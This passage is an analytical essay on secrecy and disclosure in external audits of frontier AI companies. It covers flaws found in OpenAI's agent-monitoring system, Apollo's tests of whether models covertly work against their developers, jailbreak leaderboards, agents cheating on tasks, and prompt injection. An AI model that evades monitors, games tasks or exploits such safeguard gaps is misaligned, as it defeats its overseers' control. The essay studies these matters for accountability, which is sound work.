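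METR and Redwood had also been testing a form of embedded assessment at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone from the company accompanied them on site. The researchers found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the results came out on 22 October in two versions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

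The danger of disclosure justifies secrecy more strongly here than in any of METR's other 2026 engagements. A detailed description of a gap in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to get past the system, and might even help an AI agent that came across the description. The public still learned the company's name and that the evaluators had found flaws, which is roughly what people who favour publishing the verdict and withholding the evidence would recommend.

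The need to withhold hazardous findings doesn't explain the ban on disclosing redactions, which protected only OpenAI. Knowing that OpenAI removed two passages, one of which mattered, is almost useless to an attacker, but it is the only way a journalist or a customer can tell how far to trust the summary.

Fixing vulnerabilities should also weaken the case for keeping them secret. OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in live use, though they hadn't verified this. Under coordinated disclosure, the details could then have been published, but METR and Redwood had agreed that only a summary would be.

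The researchers did this work before September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators something better.

### What the companies promised in September and asked for in October

Dario Amodei said that month that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", except for the narrow categories of redaction he had set out. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would, like Anthropic, give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI added within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

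OpenAI's more detailed document appeared on 22 September. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote that access should let assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions about its safeguards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports two conditions on publication. Developers would get time to fix problems before the findings came out, and they could request redactions. The delay for repairs is ordinary coordinated disclosure. The document also asks assessors and companies to agree on scope before testing, which gives the company a say in what assessors can find.

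Evaluators responded to the new interest in their work with an open letter setting out their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The request for protection fits METR's earlier statement that it needs to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

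Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private talks. They said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said that by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on. The sources were all anonymous, and people on one side of a negotiation often describe the other side's opening position as its final one.

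The companies reportedly feared that an evaluator's staff could learn proprietary information at one company and take it to a rival, and that published findings could reveal trade secrets. Reuters' sources did not mention attackers. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A separate person with knowledge of past dealings said the arguments are so hard to settle because what a company regards as its crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

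Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic said that seeking significant control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open whether it described some of them. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

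Amodei's September promise, as Reuters quotes it, made no exception for new evaluators. A probation period has some logic, since an evaluator who has never worked inside an AI company may misread what it sees or publish something dangerous by mistake. The company could address those mistakes with a right to comment, but a right to approve also lets it block findings that are correct and unwelcome. A new evaluator, with no reputation and no history with the company, is in the weakest position to object. Anthropic had named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

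OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This seems to conflict with the terms of its earlier engagements, since its communications and legal team had approval rights over METR's June post and the researchers in the summer pilot couldn't independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have been describing the agreements it wanted in future, in which case its policy had improved since August.

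Reuters had also seen a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, but in an audit, nearly everything the evaluator learns from private access is confidential. A standard clause can therefore give a company most of the benefits of editorial control, even if the company never asks for that control.

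Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under the Biden administration and runs Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone spells it out. No outside rule limited what evaluators had to give up for that access. The voluntary White House accord that AI executives signed in late September includes independent evaluation among its four measures but does not specify how to carry it out.

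### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first agreements since Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs). The table lists what each will do and the main limit on what it can tell the public.

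| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential material, including evidence |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
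| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are in some ways the best that OpenAI has given anyone. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to describe its working conditions publicly, and treats that right as an essential part of the deal. These terms are a large improvement on the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose a redaction.

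The terms are stricter about what Apollo hears from staff. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an employee's casual remark can be wrong or out of date, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm a problem that its own employee reported to an evaluator.

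Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. The Transluce staff start in early December and stay for six weeks, without payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affect the conclusions. It will also publish which kinds of access it asked for and which OpenAI refused.

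The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the term least explained by hazard. It covers every finding about those models, whether harmless or dangerous, so Transluce couldn't even report that OpenAI's test for deception worked well on an unreleased model. OpenAI may have an ordinary commercial reason for the ban, which is to hide from competitors what its next products can do. The ban is a serious loss for outsiders, who can test released models themselves but not internal ones.

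OpenAI's critics focused on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She objected because employees tell an evaluator what it has missed. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

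OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that there is a process for turning informal information into an official statement, and that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees, and all three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its September pledge. Korbak called the pledge an awkward overpromise that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. He had reason to be angry about being fired, but he also knew better than most outsiders what the evaluators had been able to see.

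The assessors don't claim that the pledge has been met either. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted what it calls scoped access for a team of six over four months. In the title of its announcement, it calls the arrangement a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation.

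Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that the company had dictated different terms to each assessor and could refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz thought the four were credible choices and that people should be glad OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but that it fell short of Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports, and didn't mention the stronger promise from 12 September. Goodfire's role looked to him like contract work, which seems fair for an assessment meant mainly for the client's researchers.

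Withholding is hardest to detect when a company refuses access, because nothing in the report shows that a document is missing if the evaluator never saw it. Transluce has the right to publish a list of refused requests, which partly solves this, but an evaluator can request only what it knows about. Transluce's staff are not due to arrive until December, so it is too early to tell how OpenAI will use its powers under these agreements.

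### When a government withholds its own tests

Taking the decision away from companies doesn't guarantee a better one. At a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days trying to defeat the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and products from three smaller companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but NIST never published the report on the exercise.

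Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the authorities withheld the study to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity and inclusion was a reason. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden, so the problem may not be limited to one administration. NIST and its parent department, Commerce, declined to comment.

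Safety would have been a good reason to withhold part of this report, because a catalogue of 139 working methods would help people misuse the systems, at least until the companies had repaired them. But the participants had also tested NIST's guidance for managing AI risks, and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to use. Nobody could misuse that finding, and it would have helped companies trying to follow the guidance. If the sources are right, the harmless findings were withheld along with the dangerous ones for political reasons. The administration's July 2025 AI plan then called for the kind of testing that the unpublished report described.

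In August 2026 the US government went further and kept the rules secret as well. After a White House meeting with the leading developers, the administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not plan to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations from both the left and the right signed a letter asking for its release. Some of the framework may describe tests that an attacker or a developer could exploit, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know who conducts the reviews and what happens if a model does badly. Semafor also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute, which raised fears in the UK that only Washington would be able to examine such models.

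### Sorting the omissions by reason

The table lists what readers did not get in these cases. The middle column gives the reason the people involved stated or journalists reported, and the last column gives other reasons that would fit the same facts.

| What readers did not get | Stated or reported reason | Other reasons that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any company left METR's pilot | Relationship | Legal risk |
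| Supporting details in METR's May report | The information was non-public | Trade secret, hazard, legal risk |
| Comparisons between the four companies | Relationship | None needed |
| Anything OpenAI's reviewers cut from METR's June post | The information was sensitive | Trade secret, legal risk |
| Passages in the Hugging Face report | The information was non-public | Trade secret, hazard, legal risk |
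| The original tone and emphasis of that report | OpenAI's feedback, and relationship | Legal risk |
| Most of the 61 pages on OpenAI's monitoring | The information was sensitive | Hazard, trade secret, legal risk |
| Future results on OpenAI's internal-only models | Transluce gives none | Trade secret, hazard |
| NIST's test report | Politics, according to unnamed people | Hazard |
| The US framework for reviewing models | None reported | Politics, hazard |

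Hazard appears only in the last column. It may still have played a part, since words like "sensitive" and "non-public" are broad enough to include dangerous material. But the agreements based withholding on confidentiality, which covers far more than danger. On the evidence of 2026, secrecy in frontier audits follows the interests of the company, or of the relationship with it, more closely than it follows hazard.

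One of the assessors, Transluce, already has a rule based on hazard. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of a security vulnerability if it is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, could give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and has a specific technical fix. Universal jailbreaks count as security vulnerabilities, but Transluce puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. The policy aims to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish research on flaws and to keep up the pressure on developers to fix them. The definition leaves out some dangerous knowledge in models because that knowledge has no specific fix. Still, an outsider could argue about whether a finding meets the definition, which nobody can do with the word "sensitive".

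Outsiders cannot tell several of these reasons apart. Anthropic, for example, cited both hazard and trade secrecy for its redactions to METR's November assessment, and an outsider cannot find out which would have been enough by itself.

It is just as hard to tell whether a company wants a redaction to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment. Apollo's agreement forbids redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but the rule depends on Apollo recognising when trade secrecy is a pretext and being willing to say so, even though it needs the company's cooperation for the next four months.

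No company in these cases publicly gave legal risk as its reason, but it is a plausible motive in most of them. California sued OpenAI the week of the company's November announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Such a suit gives a company's lawyers a stronger reason to keep an evaluator's findings confidential.

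Readers know about the influence of relationships only because METR and Redwood admitted it. Other evaluators may weigh relationships the same way without saying so, and their reports would then look more independent than METR's. Political motives are even harder to detect because officials rarely admit to them. In NIST's case, the public found out only because people talked to a reporter.

The redaction statements in these agreements let METR in May, and Apollo and Transluce under their November terms, tell readers whether a missing passage mattered to the conclusions. A reader who learns that an important passage is missing can treat the conclusions more cautiously, but still doesn't know whether the company was protecting the public or itself. People who have read the passage can judge that much better. In Transluce's case, they will include the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI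 Foundation's board, which is to receive the unredacted findings and can hear Transluce's complaints about the terms directly.

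## Whether a firm can be named without helping an attacker

A developer can argue against being named in an audit on the grounds that attackers who read that its safeguards are weak may switch to its model. The vendors in Gender Shades did not have this argument. Software companies have long made it about flaws in their programs, and security researchers have responded by publishing them in stages.

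### How security researchers time their reports

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw publishes it at a fixed deadline, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Without the deadline, a vendor could keep the flaw secret forever by never repairing it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing its report. If there is no fix, it publishes the report at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019).

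In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of naming vendors much earlier (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The aim was to help companies further down the supply chain. When a chip maker fixes a driver, for example, phone makers still have to build the fix into their own updates, and some may not know there is a fix to ask for.

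Willis said the change would not help attackers. The team releases no technical details or code before the deadline, and he argued that people already assume any complicated program has flaws. He conceded that a vendor with nobody downstream might get unwelcome attention for a flaw that only it could fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

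Google Project Zero publishes the results on a public page, *Reporting Transparency*. On 3 November 2026, the list for that year held 44 unfixed flaws still within the deadline, 33 of them reported to Apple. Vendors had closed another 57 in a median of 42 days, and three of those had taken longer than 90 days. Six flaws had passed the deadline without a fix. Five of them were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android software, and the oldest had been open for more than seven months.

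The list embarrasses the company that pays for it, which is some evidence that the team treats vendors alike. It is poor evidence that naming speeds up repairs, because it has no comparable figures from before the trial. Willis most wanted to shorten the delay before a fix first reaches a user's device, but the team didn't know when that happened for 46 of the 57 closed reports. The list also doesn't show whether any attacker has used it to pick a target.

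AI companies now find flaws in other people's software too, and they have chosen very different deadlines.

| Finder | Deadline if the vendor has no fix | Wait for full details after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | Open-ended by default | Not fixed in advance |

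Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines because a bug that one AI model finds is increasingly likely to turn up when somebody else runs another model over the same code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company has not always kept to its old deadline, and was still withholding serious reports that it had filed more than 90 days earlier. It gave those maintainers another 30 days. OpenAI reasoned the other way in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), expecting its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly.

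Anthropic's reasoning also applies to jailbreaks. If attackers can use AI to search for ways past a model's safeguards, an evaluator's silence protects the public for less time, and naming the developer early does less harm.

### What disclosure does to repairs and attacks

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* that disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that passes reports between the people who find flaws and vendors. Vendors patched severe flaws faster. They also patched flaws faster if the reports had gone through CERT/CC, perhaps because the centre had better lines of communication and gave them useful analysis. A good private channel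 therefore seems to have helped, as well as publicity.

The 29-day estimate is open to question. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, used the study's data to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 had survived, and compared the curve with the popular belief that publicity speeds patches. A simple plot doesn't adjust for differences between the flaws, so it can mislead in either direction, but the 29 days is still only one estimate from one period.

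A later paper, *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao, 2008), modelled the protected period that a vendor gets before publication. The length of this period affects how fast the vendor writes a patch and how good the patch is, so a body such as CERT/CC can use it to reduce total harm. An evaluator negotiating with an AI developer faces the same choice of deadline, since a rushed filter may block one wording of a jailbreak and miss another.

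The evidence on attacks concerns published exploit code, a working means of attack, which is more dangerous than a firm's name. Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that attackers gained an average of 47 days when somebody published exploit code before a patch existed. Early release of the code also didn't create urgency among the companies that had to fix the problem, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. The researchers cautioned that published code also helps antivirus firms recognise attacks, so some of the apparent rise in attacks may come from better detection.

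These findings are compatible with those of Arora and his co-authors, because disclosing that a flaw exists is different from publishing a way to exploit it. Together they support publishing the vendor's name early and the working attack late, if at all. But they come from software, where people already expect more flaws to exist. An attacker learns more from a ranking of several AI models than from a line reading "Apple, Image Codecs".

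### FAR.AI's ranking of four models

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, is the clearest test so far. The organisation used publicly documented techniques to run 1,500 attacks against each of four models, asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

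| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | About $58 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | About $278 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,200 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,200 | None |

The dollar figures estimate what somebody with FAR.AI's own tools would spend on the search. A person starting from nothing might spend far more, and an expert might find many more ways in. FAR.AI tested whether the safeguards failed but didn't measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. Its ranking therefore shows whose safeguards are easiest to break, but not which model gives the best advice once they are broken.

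FAR.AI gave every company the full findings in confidence before publication, so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public report omits operational detail that could help attackers, and FAR.AI also left some attacks it knew out of the published exercise. FAR.AI doesn't say in its announcement how long the companies had to make repairs or whether it checked that they had made any, whereas Project Zero states both the deadline and the outcome.

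Some other details FAR.AI published are harder to defend than the firms' names. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks, Grok's weakest subject, which points an attacker to a subject as well as a model. It also describes how easy it is to find the ingredients of certain attacks in public sources. FAR.AI included this to show that the developers had ignored known problems, but it could have said only that the techniques were already public.

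There is no clear public evidence that xAI or Google changed its safeguards because of the ranking, and FAR.AI published no response from either company with its results. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5 and the disclosure of a benchmark on persuasion led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in 2025, before it published the leaderboard. FAR.AI has promised to update the ranking with each major model release. Until it retests xAI and Google, there is no equivalent of the 2018 re-audit that showed how much the named face-analysis vendors had improved.

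Google and xAI had less reason than the face-analysis vendors to worry about direct comparison, since few ordinary customers choose a chatbot for its resistance to people planning attacks. FAR.AI seems to expect more from public buyers. It suggests that governments could make its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of procurement. The standard contains only defences that some developers already use.

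### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a much larger public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, and its tests of chemical and biological safeguards each cover 54 models. The table shows the chance that a single attempt gets past each of three models' safeguards. All three models were released in November.

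| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed at least once. If every attempt were independent, ten attempts at a 6.2% chance would succeed at least once about 47% of the time, compared with about 25% at 2.9%. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and developers suspend accounts. The tracker did find that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, as iAfrica reported. Gray Swan's figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because getting one request through once is much easier than finding a reusable technique that works on most requests.

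Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent contamination, which also keeps questions about weapons from attackers. In its public contests, people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. In the contest held in late November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times. Gray Swan then published a ranking that named the models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Participants who found a working technique therefore finished the contest without being told whose model it had worked on.

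The tracker also makes it hard to call any developer the worst overall. In a test of whether agents take improper short cuts, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of runs, against 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Google models resisted prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the AI reads, better than any rival. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes for a "race to the top" on safety, though the tracker is too new to show whether developers will join it.

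Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also does business with the companies it ranks. Its fundraising announcement described it as trusted by every major frontier lab, and the host of *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* introduced Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI's models did well in several of the tests. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection, with attackers getting through 94.3% of the time. Because readers can't inspect the questions, a ranking by a supplier needs published methods more than most rankings do.

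Scale Labs runs another ranking of named models, called FORTRESS. A developer could rise in a safety ranking by making its model refuse almost everything, much as surgeons improved their published death rates by avoiding the sickest patients. Scale Labs therefore publishes a second score beside the safety score, showing how often each model refuses harmless requests. The second score gives buyers useful information but almost nothing an attacker could use.

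### Grades based on documents

Evaluators can name and rank firms without attacking their models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including how they test for dangerous abilities and how they protect whistleblowers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, so a company can lose marks by not answering.

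Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute names every company and publishes the evidence, but keeps each reviewer's individual grades confidential. The confidentiality here protects the reviewers, so they can be frank about companies they may have to work with.

An attacker learns very little from these grades. An F for risk assessment may be a sign of weak safeguards, but the attacker would still have to test them. However, the index mostly grades companies on what they write down and disclose, so a developer with excellent documents and a broken filter could do well, and only someone who attacked the model would discover the flaw.

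Since the previous edition, Meta's grade had risen from a D to a D+, while OpenAI's had fallen from a C+ to a C and xAI's from a D to an F. Two of the indicators were new, which may explain some of the changes. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, but the institute noted that legal deadlines in the US and the EU were approaching, and a company preparing for those would have written one anyway.

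### Which results governments put names to

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains that the UK's AI Security Institute tests safeguards as well as capabilities. The institute's practice on naming models has varied. In 2024 it published anonymous results for five models, then later that year released joint reports with its American counterpart that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both tested before release. In the Claude report, the American institute said that publicly available jailbreaks had got past the built-in safeguards it tested in most cases, a finding that assesses a named model without describing how to attack it.

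The institute has been more guarded when comparing safeguards. Its trends report described a fortyfold difference between models without naming them. Names would be most useful in such a comparison, both to customers and to attackers. The statement that every leading model had major safety gaps carried less risk, since an attacker can't use it to choose between models.

The American body, originally the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and appears in *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, naming both those models and the American reference models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied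 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The centre publishes much less about its pre-release tests of American developers' models than about its tests of DeepSeek's. This may be because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre needed no permission to test them, whereas an American developer that lends an unreleased model can set conditions. Political and commercial motives could also explain the difference, since a report showing that a foreign rival is less safe suits both the US government and American companies. In either case, the centre evidently didn't think it was too dangerous to name a model and publish its 94% failure rate. If those details are safe to publish for DeepSeek, American developers need a better reason than danger for keeping their own figures private.

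The centre's work with the data company Scale is more open in another way. Their benchmark, DualChem, tests how models handle chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate research or for harm. Government specialists helped choose the range of questions. A shared test like this lets outsiders compare models without anyone describing how to defeat them.

### Scores that nobody can use as instructions

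Some of the most useful evidence about dangerous abilities comes as averages. In 2026 the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attempted harmless tasks that resemble parts of work with viruses. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

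The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the combined estimate of its advantage was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out either a modest benefit or none, and newer models might help more. These group figures inform the public about a serious risk without publishing anyone's conversation with a model. Naming firms may also add little in some cases. This trial measured how access to AI affected novices in general, which is what a health ministry would want to know, and it didn't rank developers.

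Readers still need to know how testers got such a number. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, sets out what a developer should report so that others can interpret its results, including which threat a test relates to, how testers drew out the model's abilities and how people scored on the same questions. A firm can meet STREAM with a poor test, because the standard covers only the quality of the reporting, but the reported details let a reader spot a poor test.

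*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. A firm ranked last can therefore object to how it was measured, as Amazon did with the face-analysis audit.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a yardstick for jailbreaks. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, modelled on the severity scores that security teams use for software flaws, gives each jailbreak from zero to three points on four questions:

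- how much it adds to what attackers can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft deals with cyberattacks, and the forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime. An agreed score would let an evaluator publish that a named model had a critical weakness while keeping the technique private. But a jailbreak gets no points for capability if other tools already offer the same help, so a weak model on the market would lower the rating of a similar flaw in a stronger one.

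### An invented finding, part by part

Suppose an evaluator tests Alder, a chatbot made by an imaginary company called Northfield. The testers get past its biological safeguards in an afternoon. They spend a week on each of three rival chatbots and fail. The table lists the parts of this finding and splits the method into facts about the test and the attack itself.

| Part published | What the public gains | What an attacker gains |
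|---|---|---|
| That an audit took place | Reporters can ask for the results | Nothing |
| Northfield's name | Customers know whom to question | Nothing, until a verdict follows |
| The verdict | Businesses using Alder can add protections or switch, and officials can ask for a repair date | A reason to try Alder |
| The score | Readers can see how far Alder lags, and later whether it has caught up | A sense of the effort needed, and a reason to skip the rivals |
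| Facts about the test, such as the testers' access and hours | Readers can judge whether the test was fair | Very little |
| The attack | Specialists can repeat the test | Most of the work already done |
| The working prompts and Alder's answers | Almost nothing for most readers | A ready-made way in, and possibly dangerous advice |

Only the verdict and score rows have substantial entries in both columns, and timing can change the balance there. If Northfield blocks the attack before the evaluator publishes, a reader who tries it will fail, but customers will still learn how the company performed.

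On the first day, the evaluator would give Northfield its full findings and privately warn rival firms in case a variant of the attack works on their models. After a week, it could announce that it had reported a safeguard problem to Northfield and give the deadline, as Project Zero does for software bugs. This is riskier than announcing a software bug because readers may not assume that every chatbot has such a weakness, so the evaluator might leave out that the problem concerns biology. Once it had confirmed the repair, it would publish the verdict and the score.

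The difficult case is a company that does nothing. Project Zero's deadlines have force because it publishes the technical report when they expire. An evaluator can't reasonably do the same with a method that helps people make weapons. It can publish only that Northfield had 30 days and that Alder is still open to attack, which would embarrass Northfield in front of customers and regulators but also alert attackers. The evaluator would probably do better to take the details to a government body first, and publish the verdict if officials fail to act.

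### Does a ranking tell attackers which model to choose?

Publishing a ranking of named firms helps attackers, and people who publish rankings should admit it. FAR.AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much money a ranking saves an attacker. Suppose an attacker has FAR.AI's tools but hasn't seen its ranking, tries the four models in random order and gives up on each after spending $300. On average, this attacker spends about $200 on the two strong models before reaching a weak one, then about $168 on whichever of Grok and Gemini came up first, for a total of about $370. An attacker who had read the ranking would go straight to Grok and spend $58, saving about $310.

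That is a trivial sum for anyone seriously preparing an attack, but the saving grows as weak models become rarer. If only one model in twenty were weak, the same blind search would waste an average of $2,850 before finding it. Naming the last weak firm in an industry therefore helps attackers more than naming one of several, although it also puts far more pressure on that firm.

The calculation leaves out people who would otherwise give up. FAR.AI itself describes an attacker's search as a race to find a vulnerable model before giving up or attracting the attention of security staff. A ranking shortens the search, probably most for amateurs, who don't know which models to try and are the people safeguards are most likely to stop.

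Attackers already try different models without help from auditors, though. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described a platform that gave users in restricted regions access to Claude. When Claude refused a prompt, the platform automatically sent it to other models with more permissive safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. This is a single case, but it shows that people can find a model with weak safeguards by trial and error, even if auditors don't name it.

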